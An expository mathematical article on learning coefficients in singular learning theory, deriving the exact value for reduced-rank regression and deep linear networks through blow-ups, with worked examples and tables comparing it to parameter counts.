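# Learning coefficients of reduced-rank regression and deep linear networks

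## What a learning coefficient measures, and why linear networks are singular

The learning coefficient λ measures how complex a statistical model is relative to the source of its data. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s. In a textbook model, λ is half the number of parameters. When many parameter settings produce the same predictions, as in a neural network, λ is usually smaller, and finding it requires algebraic geometry. Linear networks multiply an input vector by a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. They are among the few layered models with an exact formula for λ. Statisticians have long used the two-layer version under the name reduced-rank regression.

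### The free energy and the generalisation error

Bayesian learning starts from a model p(x|w), which assigns a probability density to an observation x for each value of a parameter vector w with d components, and from a prior density φ(w) over the parameters. The data are n independent observations X_1, ..., X_n from a true density q(x). Averaging the likelihood of the data over the prior gives the marginal likelihood, and its negative logarithm is the free energy:

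F_n = −log ∫ p(X_1|w) ··· p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw

Statisticians compare models by this quantity, the lower the better. The integral is rarely easy to compute, so its behaviour for large n matters a good deal. Let L_n(w) be the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the sample, and let w_0 be an optimal parameter, one that brings the model as close to the truth as it can get. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the general expansion, which he had proved in earlier papers:

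F_n = nL_n(w_0) + λ log n − (θ−1) log log n + O_p(1)

The first term is the loss of the best available parameter, and λ log n is the added loss from not knowing in advance which parameter that is. The multiplicity θ is a positive integer, and it contributes a correction that grows slowly with n. Between a thousand and a million samples, log n doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, while log log n rises only from 1.9 to 2.6. The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

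The same λ also governs Bayesian prediction error. The Bayesian predictive density for the next observation is the ratio of two successive marginal likelihoods, so the expected loss on observation n+1 is the expected increase in free energy from n to n+1. Subtracting the entropy of the true distribution, which no predictor can avoid, leaves the expected generalisation error G(n). Miki Aoyagi's survey of her results, *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (2010), gives G(n) ≈ λ/n − (θ−1)/(n log n), where the leading term is the slope of λ log n. With λ = 6 and a thousand samples, the expected generalisation error is therefore about 0.006.

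### Two definitions of λ

Both definitions use the average error function K(w), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution q(x) to the model p(x|w). This is the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over data drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the parameters w where the model equals q.

Subtracting nL_n(w_0) from the free energy leaves the negative logarithm of the integral of exp(−nK_n(w)) against the prior, where K_n is a sample average with mean K. The random difference between K_n and K affects only the bounded remainder, so we need to find how fast ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw shrinks as n grows. Parameters with K(w) far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to this integral, while those with K(w) below 1/n contribute nearly their full prior weight, so the integral roughly measures the volume of the region where K(w) is less than about 1/n.

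That suggests the first definition. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(θ−1)

for some constant c > 0, and this fixes both λ and θ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, read the exponent as a number of bits: when the tolerance ε is already small and θ = 1, halving it again takes λ more bits of information about the parameter. A low λ means a roomy basin, in which one can be careless about w and still predict well.

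The second definition uses the zeta function of the model,

ζ(s) = ∫ K(w)^s φ(w) dw

The integral converges when s has a positive real part. As s decreases below zero, K(w)^s grows without bound near the optimal parameters, and the integral eventually diverges. The function still continues analytically to the whole complex plane except for isolated poles, all of them negative rational numbers. The largest pole is −λ, and its order is θ. Equivalently, λ is the value of c at which the integral of K(w)^(−c) stops being finite. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) defines λ this way. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT.

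To see why the definitions agree, slice the parameter space by the value of K. The slice with K between ε and ε + dε has volume V′(ε)dε, so ζ(s) is the integral of ε^s V′(ε). If V′(ε) behaves like ε^(λ−1) (−log ε)^(θ−1), the part of that integral between 0 and 1 is

∫ ε^(s+λ−1) (−log ε)^(θ−1) dε = (θ−1)! / (s+λ)^θ

which has a pole of order θ at s = −λ. An inverse transform runs the argument backwards, from poles to volumes. The match goes beyond the leading term, since the exponents in the full expansion of V(ε) are exactly the poles of the zeta function, a fact that *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) takes as its starting point. Slicing also recovers the free energy. Put exp(−nε) in place of ε^s, substitute t = nε, and the integral comes out as a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(θ−1), whose negative logarithm is λ log n − (θ−1) log log n plus a constant.

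Some authors build the zeta function from the square root of K instead of K, so their threshold is 2λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives the conversion.

### Two cases by hand

Take two parameters a and b, and let K = a² + b² on the disc of radius 1, with a uniform weight. The set where K < ε is a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε, and the exponent is 1 with no logarithm. In polar coordinates the zeta function is

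ζ(s) = ∫ r^(2s) 2πr dr = π/(s+1)

with r running from 0 to 1. It has a simple pole at −1. Both routes give λ = 1 and θ = 1.

Now let K = a²b² on the square where a and b each run from −1 to 1. The error is zero along both axes, and the set where K < ε is the cross-shaped region |ab| < √ε. In the positive quarter of the square, every b counts when a < √ε, and b must stay below √ε/a when a is larger. The area of that quarter is √ε + √ε log(1/√ε), and four of them make

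V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε (−log ε)

The second term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and θ = 2. The zeta function is the product of two one-dimensional integrals, each equal to 2/(2s+1), so ζ(s) = 1/(s+1/2)², which has a double pole at s = −1/2.

Both models have two parameters, but their low-error sets differ greatly in size. At ε = 0.0001, the set takes up one ten-thousandth of the disc for the first model and about one eighteenth of the square for the second. With 10,000 samples, the complexity part of the free energy, ignoring the bounded remainder, is 9.2 for the first model and 4.6 − 2.2 = 2.4 for the second.

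The second case was easy because a²b² is a monomial. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates turns any K of the kind considered here into a monomial near each point. In Watanabe's formulation, K becomes the product of the u_j^(2k_j) in the new coordinates u_1, ..., u_d, and the volume element picks up a factor that behaves like the product of the |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j+1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all the patches needed to cover the space, and θ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach this minimum. For a²b², both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2. The function a² + b² needs a change of coordinates first. Setting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1+v²) and da db = |u| du dv, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 2/2 = 1. This substitution, called a blow-up, pulls out the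 common factor u² and leaves 1+v², which is never zero. Larger models need many blow-ups in succession.

Aoyagi also proves two rules that shorten such calculations. If K is a sum of non-negative functions that share no parameters, their learning coefficients add, which is another way to get 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for a² + b². If K is a sum of squares f_1² + ... + f_m², replacing the f's with any other functions that generate the same ideal changes neither λ nor θ. Two sets of functions generate the same ideal when each function in either set is a combination of the functions in the other, with analytic coefficients.

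### Why half the parameter count is a ceiling

A regular model has a single optimal parameter w_0, and the matrix J of second derivatives of K at w_0 is positive definite. Near w_0, K is about ½(w−w_0)ᵀJ(w−w_0), which a linear change of coordinates turns into a sum of d squares. The set where K < ε is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and θ = 1. The free energy then contains the term (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978. *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) explains the same penalty by approximating the likelihood integral. The likelihood is approximately Gaussian around its peak, and a d-dimensional Gaussian integral contributes a factor n^(−d/2).

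In a singular model one of these conditions fails, and λ can be lower than its regular value of d/2 but not higher. At an optimal parameter w_0 in the interior of the parameter space, K reaches its minimum of zero, so near w_0 it is at most some constant C times the squared distance from w_0. The low-error set therefore contains a ball of radius √(ε/C), whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The set may be much larger than this ball, but its volume cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2) as ε goes to zero, so λ ≤ d/2. The argument requires the prior to be positive at w_0.

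How far λ falls depends on the true distribution as well as on the model. Drton and Plummer show this in a simulation with a mixture of two normal distributions, whose three parameters are a mixing weight and two means. They drew 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100, computed the marginal likelihood of each, and plotted twice its logarithm, relative to the likelihood under the true distribution, against log n. The slope should be −2λ. When the data came from a real two-part mixture, the fitted slope was −2.98, close to the −3 expected for three parameters. When the data came from a single normal distribution, the fitted slope was −1.62 and the theoretical value is −1.5, so λ is half as large even though the model and prior are the same. The agreement in the second case is rough, but the samples are small for an asymptotic theorem.

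### The two linear models

Reduced-rank regression predicts N outputs from M inputs through H hidden units:

y = BAx + noise

Here A is an H×M matrix, B is an N×H matrix, and the noise is Gaussian with unit variance in each output. The product BA has rank at most H, which is why the model is called reduced-rank regression. Let B_0A_0 be the matrix that generated the data. Its rank r is called the true rank.

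The divergence between two Gaussians with unit variance is half the squared distance between their means, so

K(A, B) = ½ E‖(BA − B_0A_0)x‖²

with the expectation over the inputs. Write Δ for BA − B_0A_0 and S for the matrix of second moments E[xxᵀ]. Then K equals half the trace of ΔSΔᵀ, and it lies between ½ s_min ‖Δ‖² and ½ s_max ‖Δ‖², where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. If s_min is positive, K and ‖Δ‖² differ by no more than constant factors. A constant factor rescales ε in V(ε) and leaves the exponents alone. For the purpose of finding λ and θ one may thus forget the inputs and study

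‖BA − B_0A_0‖²

Likewise, the noise variance does not affect the learning coefficient, because changing it only multiplies K by a constant. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) uses this form of K in its experiments and notes that the zero set of K has complicated singularities.

A deep linear network has L weight matrices, y = W_L ··· W_2 W_1 x + noise, with layer widths d_0 (input) to d_L (output), so that W_j has size d_j × d_(j−1). With L = 2 this is reduced-rank regression, where d_0, d_1 and d_2 are M, H and N. The same argument replaces K by the squared distance between the product W_L ··· W_1 and the true matrix. As a function of x, such a network does nothing that a single matrix could not do, but Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out that it is worth studying because the geometry of its parameters is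 far from trivial. Even in the smallest example, with one input, one hidden unit, one output and a true matrix of zero, K is proportional to a²b², the second case above.

### Where the singularity comes from

Take any invertible H×H matrix G. Then

BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA)

so the pair (GA, BG⁻¹) makes exactly the same predictions as (A, B). A deep network has this freedom at every hidden layer, with a separate G for each. No optimal parameter is ever alone, and the model cannot be regular. (Transposing the product gives another symmetry, of a different kind. It reverses the order of the layers without changing the norm, so λ is the same for M inputs and N outputs as for N inputs and M outputs.)

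The freedom to insert G has only a mild effect on its own. A network with three inputs, two hidden units and five outputs has 2×3 + 5×2 = 16 parameters. If the true rank is 2, the optimal parameters form one smooth four-dimensional surface, traced out by varying the four entries of G. K is constant along this surface and grows quadratically in the remaining 12 directions, so λ is 12/2 = 6, whereas a regular model with 16 parameters would have λ = 16/2 = 8. The number 12 is also the dimension of the set of 5×3 matrices of rank at most 2. In general that dimension is H(M+N−H), if H is no larger than M or N.

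The analysis is harder when r is below H. Suppose the truth in the same network has rank 1. One hidden unit is enough to represent it, and the other is surplus. If the five weights leading out of the surplus unit are zero, the three weights leading into it can take any values. If the weights leading in are zero, the weights leading out are free. These two families of optimal parameters cross where all eight weights are zero, as the two axes cross in a²b² = 0. Near the crossing, the surplus unit adds to BA only products of small incoming and small outgoing weights, so K grows with the fourth power of the distance in those eight directions, and no quadratic approximation describes it. Drton and Plummer make the same point using the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the map from (A, B) to BA, whose rank can fall below its maximum only where BA has rank less than H. These cases also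 matter when estimating the rank from data, since the candidate models then include one with a hidden unit too many.

The global coefficient λ measures the low-error volume over the whole parameter space. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined the same way, but over a small ball around one optimal parameter. The LLC can vary between a network's optimal parameters. λ is the smallest LLC, as *Programs as Singularities* (2025) states.

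### Standing assumptions

The exact formulas for linear networks assume that the truth is realisable, meaning that the data come from a linear map with Gaussian noise and r is no larger than any layer width. K then reaches zero, and a technical requirement of the theory, relatively finite variance, holds automatically. This requires the mean log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other to be at least a constant times the mean of its square. Lau and colleagues note that realisability holds by construction when a known network generates the training labels, but that for real data it is unclear whether even the weaker requirement of relatively finite variance is reasonable.

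The prior must be smooth and positive on a compact region whose interior includes the most degenerate optimal parameters. Its exact shape does not affect λ or θ, because a positive prior lies between two positive constants near an optimal parameter, and Aoyagi shows that this leaves both values unchanged. However, a prior that vanishes at the singularities can raise λ above d/2.

Finally, the inputs' covariance matrix must have full rank, which makes s_min positive. If one input were a linear combination of the others, some non-zero errors Δ would not change any prediction, and the network would behave as if it had fewer inputs.

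### Upper bounds before 2005

Before 2005, the literature contained only upper bounds on λ for reduced-rank regression and several other layered models. Aoyagi cites one from 2003 by Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe. Upper bounds are easy to find because λ is a minimum, so estimating the volume of any part of the low-error set gives one. For example, if the true matrix is zero, then ‖BA‖² < ε whenever B is smaller than a suitable constant times √ε and A is anywhere in its bounded range. The volume of these parameters is proportional to ε^(NH/2), so λ ≤ NH/2, and by symmetry λ ≤ MH/2.

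An exact value also requires a proof that no other piece is larger, which means resolving the singularity completely for every choice of M, N, H and r. One usual shortcut is to read the threshold off the Newton polyhedron, a convex shape built from the exponents in K. It fails here because these functions are degenerate in the sense that breaks the method, and their singular points are not isolated. The many known thresholds over the complex numbers can't be used either, because they never exceed 1 and the real ones can. For a² + b² + c², the complex threshold is 1 and the real one is 3/2. With two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and a true matrix of zero, the simple bound above gives λ ≤ 2, while the theorem Aoyagi and Watanabe proved in 2005 gives λ = 3/2.

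## The exact value for reduced-rank regression (2005)

The value 3/2 for two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs comes from a formula that covers every choice of M, N, H and r. Aoyagi and Watanabe published it in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (*Neural Networks*, 2005). Stochastic complexity is another name for the free energy. The formula has four cases, which correspond to the places where one quadratic function of an integer k can have its minimum. A fairly short proof shows where that function comes from.

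### The theorem

Given the standing assumptions on the truth, the prior and the inputs, λ and θ depend only on the three layer widths and the true rank. Aoyagi restates the theorem in the 2010 survey in essentially this form:

| Condition | λ | θ |
|---|---|---|
| N+r ≤ M+H, M+r ≤ N+H and H+r ≤ M+N, with M+N+H+r even | [2(H+r)(M+N) + 2MN − (H+r)² − M² − N²]/8 | 1 |
| The same three inequalities, with M+N+H+r odd | The same value plus 1/8 | 2 |
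| M+H < N+r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N+H < M+r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M+N < H+r | MN/2 | 1 |

The first two rows are one case, split by whether a sum is even or odd. The other three rows apply when one layer is wider than the other two combined, minus r. That layer is the output layer in the third row, the input layer in the fourth and the hidden layer in the fifth. No two of these three conditions can hold at once. For example, adding M+H < N+r and N+H < M+r gives H < r, which would make the hidden layer too narrow to represent the true function.

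Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, write the first row more compactly:

λ = MN/2 − (M+N−H−r)²/8

Ordinary linear regression, with a free N×M matrix, has λ = MN/2, so the second term is the reduction from writing the matrix as a product of two others. This reduction shrinks to zero when H + r reaches M + N, and beyond that the fifth row applies. The formulas also agree at the other two borders, so λ does not jump between cases.

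### Removing the true rank

The proof begins by splitting K into a part that accounts for the true matrix and a part that behaves as if the true matrix were zero. In suitable bases for the inputs and outputs, the true matrix has an r×r identity block in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A fixed change of basis alters ‖BA − B_0A_0‖² by at most constant factors, so it doesn't change λ or θ. This works for any true matrix of rank r, so the size of its entries and its singular values don't affect λ or θ.

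At an optimal parameter, B maps the first r columns of A to the r columns of the identity block, so those columns of A are linearly independent. They remain independent nearby. Reordering the hidden units if necessary, we can make the top r×r block of these columns invertible. There is then an invertible matrix G, which depends analytically on A, that turns the first r columns into an identity block with zeros below it. Inserting G between the layers, as the symmetry BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA) allows, gives

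GA = [ I, P ; 0, Q ]  and  BG⁻¹ = [ R, S ; T, U ]

where a semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower one. Here R is r×r, Q is (H−r)×(M−r) and U is (N−r)×(H−r), and these fix the sizes of the other blocks. Passing to the new coordinates multiplies the volume element by a factor that stays away from zero. The error matrix is now

BA − B_0A_0 = [ R − I, RP + SQ ; T, TP + UQ ]

By Aoyagi's rule about ideals, any set of functions that generates the same ideal as these entries will do. The entries of T are in the ideal, so TP can be dropped from the lower right block. The entries of R − I are in it too, so P can replace RP in the upper right. What remains is

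R − I,  T,  P + SQ,  UQ

Finally, take P + SQ as a coordinate in place of P. The first three blocks then consist of plain coordinates, r² + r(N−r) + r(M−r) = r(M+N−r) of them, and none of these occurs in UQ. Each contributes a simple square to K and hence 1/2 to λ. The learning coefficients of functions with separate parameters add, so

λ = r(M+N−r)/2 + (the learning coefficient of ‖UQ‖²)

Aoyagi also proves that, for multiplicities θ, the values of θ − 1 add. A plain square has θ = 1 and contributes nothing to this sum, so the overall θ is the multiplicity of ‖UQ‖².

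This leftover function is again a reduced-rank regression, with a true matrix of zero and all three widths lowered by r. If r equals one of the widths, the leftover function vanishes, so λ = r(M+N−r)/2 and θ = 1. This is why λ was 6 for the network with three inputs, two hidden units, five outputs and true rank 2. Liu and Suzuki work out another such case, with M = 3, N = 4, H = 3 and r = 3. Since M+H = 6 is less than N+r = 7, the third row of the table applies and gives λ = (9 − 9 + 12)/2 = 6, which agrees with r(M+N−r)/2 = 3 × 4/2.

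### The first blow-up

We still need to find λ and θ for ‖BA‖². To simplify the notation, we write M, H and N for the lowered widths until we reintroduce r at the end.

Of all the points where BA = 0, only the origin, where A and B are both zero, needs resolving. Multiplying both matrices by a small number t multiplies ‖BA‖² by the constant t⁴ and moves any optimal parameter as close to the origin as we like. Every neighbourhood of the origin therefore contains rescaled copies of all the other optimal parameters. If the integral of K^(−c) diverges near one of them, it also diverges near the origin, so the origin has the smallest exponent.

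Now blow up at A = 0. Some entry of A is the largest in absolute value. By reordering the inputs and the hidden units we can put it in the top left corner, and we call it u. (Each choice of largest entry gives one patch, and the patches differ only by this reordering.) Every other entry is u times a number between −1 and 1, so

A = u · [ 1, α ; β, D ]

where α is a row of M−1 numbers, β is a column of H−1 numbers, and D is an (H−1)×(M−1) matrix. The matrix A has HM entries. One of them became u and the other HM−1 each gave up a factor u, so the volume element gains the factor |u|^(HM−1).

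The next move is the step of Gaussian elimination that clears the first row and column. Write b for the first column of B and B_1 for the remaining columns, and introduce

c_1 = b + B_1β  and  A_1 = D − βα

as coordinates in place of b and D. Neither substitution changes volumes. Multiplying out,

BA = u · [ c_1, c_1α + B_1A_1 ]

The entries of c_1 are in the ideal once the common factor u has been taken out, so the term c_1α can go. For the purpose of finding λ and θ, K is now

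u² (‖c_1‖² + ‖B_1A_1‖²)

The bracket contains N plain squares and a smaller matrix product, in which A_1 is (H−1)×(M−1) and B_1 is N×(H−1). This product has one fewer hidden unit and one fewer input than the original.

### Repeating the step

A coordinate that appears squared in K and to the power p−1 in the volume element gives p/2 as a candidate for λ, and λ is the smallest candidate. For u, the power in the volume element is HM−1, so the first candidate is HM/2. This is also the simple upper bound from making A small and leaving B free.

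The bracket is zero where c_1 = 0 and B_1A_1 = 0, so we must blow up again, this time shrinking c_1 and A_1 together. Shrinking A_1 alone would not help, because ‖c_1‖² would then share no common factor with the rest of the bracket. Together, c_1 and A_1 have N + (H−1)(M−1) coordinates, and v is the largest of them in absolute value.

Suppose v is an entry of c_1. Factoring v² out of the bracket leaves 1 plus a sum of squares, which is never zero. In this patch, K is therefore u²v² times a nonvanishing factor, so the resolution is complete here. The new coordinate gives the candidate [N + (H−1)(M−1)]/2.

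If v is an entry of A_1, the work goes on. Taking out v² leaves a rescaled c_1 and a matrix A_1 that has an entry equal to 1, and the same elimination step applies. It produces a new column c_2 of N plain coordinates and a still smaller product:

u²v² (‖c_1‖² + ‖c_2‖² + ‖B_2A_2‖²)

where A_2 is (H−2)×(M−2). The next blow-up shrinks c_1, c_2 and A_2 together, which makes 2N + (H−2)(M−2) coordinates.

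The pattern continues. After k rounds of elimination there are k columns of N plain coordinates and an (H−k)×(M−k) matrix A_k. The blow-up that shrinks all of them involves

C(k) = (H−k)(M−k) + kN

coordinates, and it puts forward C(k)/2. (C(k) is also the codimension of the set of optimal parameters at which A has rank k.) The rounds end when A_k runs out of rows or columns, so k goes from 0 to the smaller of H and M. At that point the bracket contains only plain squares, and one last blow-up makes K a monomial there as well. None of the later blow-ups touches the coordinates that earlier ones produced, so their exponents stay as they were. Every patch is now resolved, and

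λ = ½ × (the smallest C(k))

The last patch contains a coordinate for every k, and these coordinates can all be zero at the same point. θ is therefore the number of values of k that minimize C(k).

### Minimising over k

Going from k to k+1 changes C by

C(k+1) − C(k) = 2k + 1 − s,  with s = H + M − N

So C falls while 2k+1 is less than s and rises once 2k+1 is greater than s. If 2k+1 equals s for some k in the range, then C(k) and C(k+1) tie for the minimum. At most one such tie can occur, so θ is never more than 2.

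If s is zero or negative, the output layer is at least as wide as the other two layers together, and C never decreases as k increases. The minimum is therefore at k = 0, and λ = HM/2.

At the opposite extreme, C falls all the way to the end of the range. When H ≤ M, the range ends at k = H, and C falls that far if M ≥ H + N, which gives λ = HN/2. When M ≤ H, the range ends at k = M, and C falls that far if H ≥ M + N, which gives λ = MN/2. These two cases and the previous extreme are the three lopsided cases.

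Otherwise the minimum is in the interior. For even s it lies at k = s/2, where C = HM − s²/4. For odd s the best integers are the two neighbours (s−1)/2 and (s+1)/2, and C is larger by 1/4. Halving gives

λ = HM/2 − (H+M−N)²/8

plus 1/8 in the odd case, with θ = 2. Multiplied out, the expression becomes

[2HM + 2HN + 2MN − H² − M² − N²]/8

This is symmetric in the three widths, although C(k) is not. When the true matrix is zero, swapping the widths of the hidden and input layers changes the number of parameters but not λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, proved a symmetry of this kind for any number of layers and called it surprising.

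To restore the true rank, replace M, H and N by M−r, H−r and N−r, and add r(M+N−r)/2. Using the symmetry, the interior value is

(M−r)(N−r)/2 − (M+N−H−r)²/8 + r(M+N−r)/2 = MN/2 − (M+N−H−r)²/8

which is Liu and Suzuki's form of the first row. For the third row, (H−r)(M−r)/2 + r(M+N−r)/2 comes to (HM − Hr + Nr)/2, and its condition (M−r) + (H−r) < N−r becomes M+H < N+r. The other two rows follow in the same way. The lowered widths add up to M+H+N−3r, which is odd exactly when M+N+H+r is odd, so the condition for θ = 2 also carries over.

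### Two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs

The smallest network in which an interior k minimizes C(k) has M = N = H = 2. With a true matrix of zero, C(0) = 4, C(1) = 1 + 2 = 3 and C(2) = 4. The minimum is 3, so λ = 3/2 and θ = 1. The simple bounds from before 2005, which come from making either A or B small, correspond to k = 0 and k = 2, and both equal 2. The lower value comes from a region where neither matrix need be small compared with the other, but both are close to rank 1 and their product is nearly zero.

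After the first blow-up, A_1 is a single number a, B_1 is a single column b_2, and K is u²(‖c_1‖² + a²‖b_2‖²) with |u|³ in the volume element, which gives the candidate 4/2. The second blow-up shrinks three coordinates together, the two entries of c_1 and a. It adds the factor v² and gives the candidate 3/2. In the patch where a is the largest of the three, the bracket becomes ‖c_1‖² + ‖b_2‖², a sum of four squares, and the final blow-up gives 4/2 again.

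With true rank 1, the first step of the proof contributes 1 × (2+2−1)/2 = 3/2. The leftover network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so ‖UQ‖² is a²b², which has λ = 1/2 and θ = 2. The total is therefore λ = 2, with θ = 2. Consistent with this, C(0) and C(1) are both 1 for the lowered widths. With true rank 2, the first step contributes 2 × (2+2−2)/2 = 2 and nothing is left over, so λ = 2 and θ = 1.

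The general formula confirms all three. In it, MN/2 is 2, and (M+N−H−r)²/8 is 1/2, 1/8 and 0 for r = 0, 1 and 2. The sum M+N+H+r is odd only for r = 1, where the extra 1/8 brings λ back to 2. So true ranks 1 and 2 have the same λ and differ only in θ. With 10,000 samples, the complexity part of the free energy, again without the bounded remainder, is 13.8 for r = 0, 18.4 − 2.2 = 16.2 for r = 1 and 18.4 for r = 2.

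### What goes wrong if the blow-ups stop early

Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory already included the calculation of the value 3/2 as a worked example. In a master's thesis at Seoul National University, *A Viewpoint of Algebraic Geometry in Singular Learning Theory*, Han (2018) repeats that calculation and tries to extend it to larger square networks. The extension shows why one must follow every patch to the end.

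For M = N = H = p with a true matrix of zero, Han's thesis blows up A, clears the first row, blows up once more and obtains λ = (p² − p + 1)/2, which equals C(1)/2. This is correct for p = 2 and 3, but at p = 4 the values of C(k) are 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16, so the correct λ is 6, from k = 2, while Han's formula gives 6.5. Han examines the patch where the largest coordinate belongs to c_1, and K is a monomial there. In the patches where the largest coordinate belongs to A_1, the bracket can still vanish, and resolving them may give a smaller candidate for λ. Completing one patch therefore gives only an upper bound for λ.

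For true rank 1, Han gives p²/2. This agrees with the theorem at width 2, where both give 2, but only by coincidence. At width 3 the theorem gives 4 (3/2 from the leftover 2×2×2 network and 5/2 from the true rank), whereas p²/2 is 4.5. The calculation also wrongly rescales the entries of the true matrix along with the parameters and counts them in the volume element, although they are fixed numbers. Han's remaining case, a single hidden unit with a true matrix of zero, is sound. There ‖BA‖² is the product of ‖A‖² and ‖B‖², so λ is half the smaller of M and N, as C(0) = M and C(1) = N also show.

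### The published proof

Aoyagi and Watanabe also proved the theorem by recursive blow-ups. The derivation above differs from theirs mainly in bookkeeping. It collects the candidates into the single function C(k), so choosing between the four cases becomes minimising a quadratic.

Aoyagi's 2010 survey states the reduced-rank result without proof, but it writes out an induction of the same type for a harder family, the Vandermonde matrix type singularities. These arise in networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and in mixtures of normal distributions. Each step of the induction blows up one of the two weight matrices, subtracts multiples of its first row from the other rows, absorbs the corresponding sums into the other matrix, and uses the rule about ideals to discard what has become redundant. This increases the number of cleared hidden units from H′ to H′+1.

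The difference is in the exponents. Suppose a tanh network has one input and one output, and hidden unit i has incoming weight b_i and outgoing weight a_i. For a true function of zero, the ideal is generated by the sums of a_i b_i, a_i b_i³, a_i b_i⁵ and so on through the odd powers in the Taylor series. Scaling every b_i by a factor v takes v out of the first sum, v³ out of the second and v⁵ out of the third. No common factor can be taken out to leave a smaller version of the same problem, and the candidates become fractions whose denominators grow with the number of blow-ups. In the linear network, every new coordinate enters K squared. Each round leaves some plain squares and a smaller matrix product, which is why the recursion closes.

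In later work, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also reduce the problem to matrices whose product is zero, but then use the representation theory of quivers, which studies diagrams of vector spaces joined by linear maps, instead of blow-ups.

### Why an exact value for every size was unusual

Hayashi (2020), in *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, lists eleven kinds of singular model whose learning coefficients researchers had studied, including mixtures, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models and non-negative matrix factorisation. By Hayashi's account, only the 2005 result on reduced-rank regression had given the exact value in all cases. That may be slightly too strong, since Aoyagi credits Dmitry Rusakov and Dan Geiger with the learning coefficients of naive Bayesian networks, and Piotr Zwiernik with those of directed tree models with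 hidden variables. But Rusakov and Geiger's result was for binary features and a hidden variable with two states. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, explains that learning coefficients are estimated by simulation because few values are known.

Part of the difficulty is that no general procedure exists. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but someone has to find one. A model is also an infinite family of functions, one for each choice of sizes and each type of true distribution, and a computation for one size does not give the answer for the next, as the 4×4×4 network shows.

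The other models in Aoyagi's survey show that answers were usually partial. A restricted Boltzmann machine connects L observable binary units with K hidden ones. The survey gives λ = LK/4 when all the true weights are zero and L is greater than K, but mostly upper and lower bounds for more hidden units or other true weights. For tanh networks, it gives an exact formula when there is one input. With more inputs, it gives only upper bounds, which Aoyagi conjectured to be exact. Work on such networks was still producing bounds in 2026, as the title of *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) indicates. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call exact computation "generally impossible" for realistic machine-learning models.

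A formula that holds for all sizes can also be carried over to other models. Latent Dirichlet allocation, the subject of Hayashi's paper, is a model of text in which each document mixes several topics and each topic is a probability distribution over words. The table of word probabilities by document is then a product of two matrices, like BA, except that every column of both factors must consist of non-negative numbers that add up to one. Let M be the size of the vocabulary, N the number of documents, H the number of topics in the model and r the true number. Hayashi eliminates the constraints by changing variables and finds

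λ = (M−1)/2 + (the reduced-rank value for M−1, N−1, H−1 and r−1)

Multiplied out, this is N/2 less than the reduced-rank value for M, N, H and r. Each document lowers λ by 1/2, the contribution of one parameter, because its word probabilities must sum to one. All four cases of the 2005 theorem reappear with the same conditions, as does the multiplicity of 2 when M+N+H+r is odd.

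## How the value depends on the true rank and compares with half the parameter count

Take a network with six inputs and six outputs. Ordinary regression with a free 6×6 matrix has λ = 36/2 = 18, and for up to six hidden units the 2005 theorem reduces to

λ = 18 − (12 − H − r)²/8

plus 1/8 when H + r is odd. With six hidden units, the values are:

| True rank r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
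| λ | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 17.5 | 18 | 18 |
| θ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The model has 72 parameters whatever the true rank, so half the parameter count is 36. The learning coefficient λ is at most 18, which is half of that, and it falls by a quarter from this maximum to 13.5 when the true matrix is zero.

The formula depends on H and r only through their sum, so a network with six hidden units that learns the zero matrix has the same λ, 13.5, as a network with three hidden units that learns a rank-3 matrix.

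### Three parameter counts

With the true rank fixed at 3 and the number of hidden units H varying, λ can be compared with three natural counts: half the number of weights, H(M+N)/2; half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank at most H, which is H(M+N−H)/2 when H ≤ min(M, N); and MN/2, the value of λ for ordinary regression.

| Hidden units H | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
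| Half the dimension of the rank-H set | 13.5 | 16 | 17.5 | 18 |
| Ordinary regression | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| λ | 13.5 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| θ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

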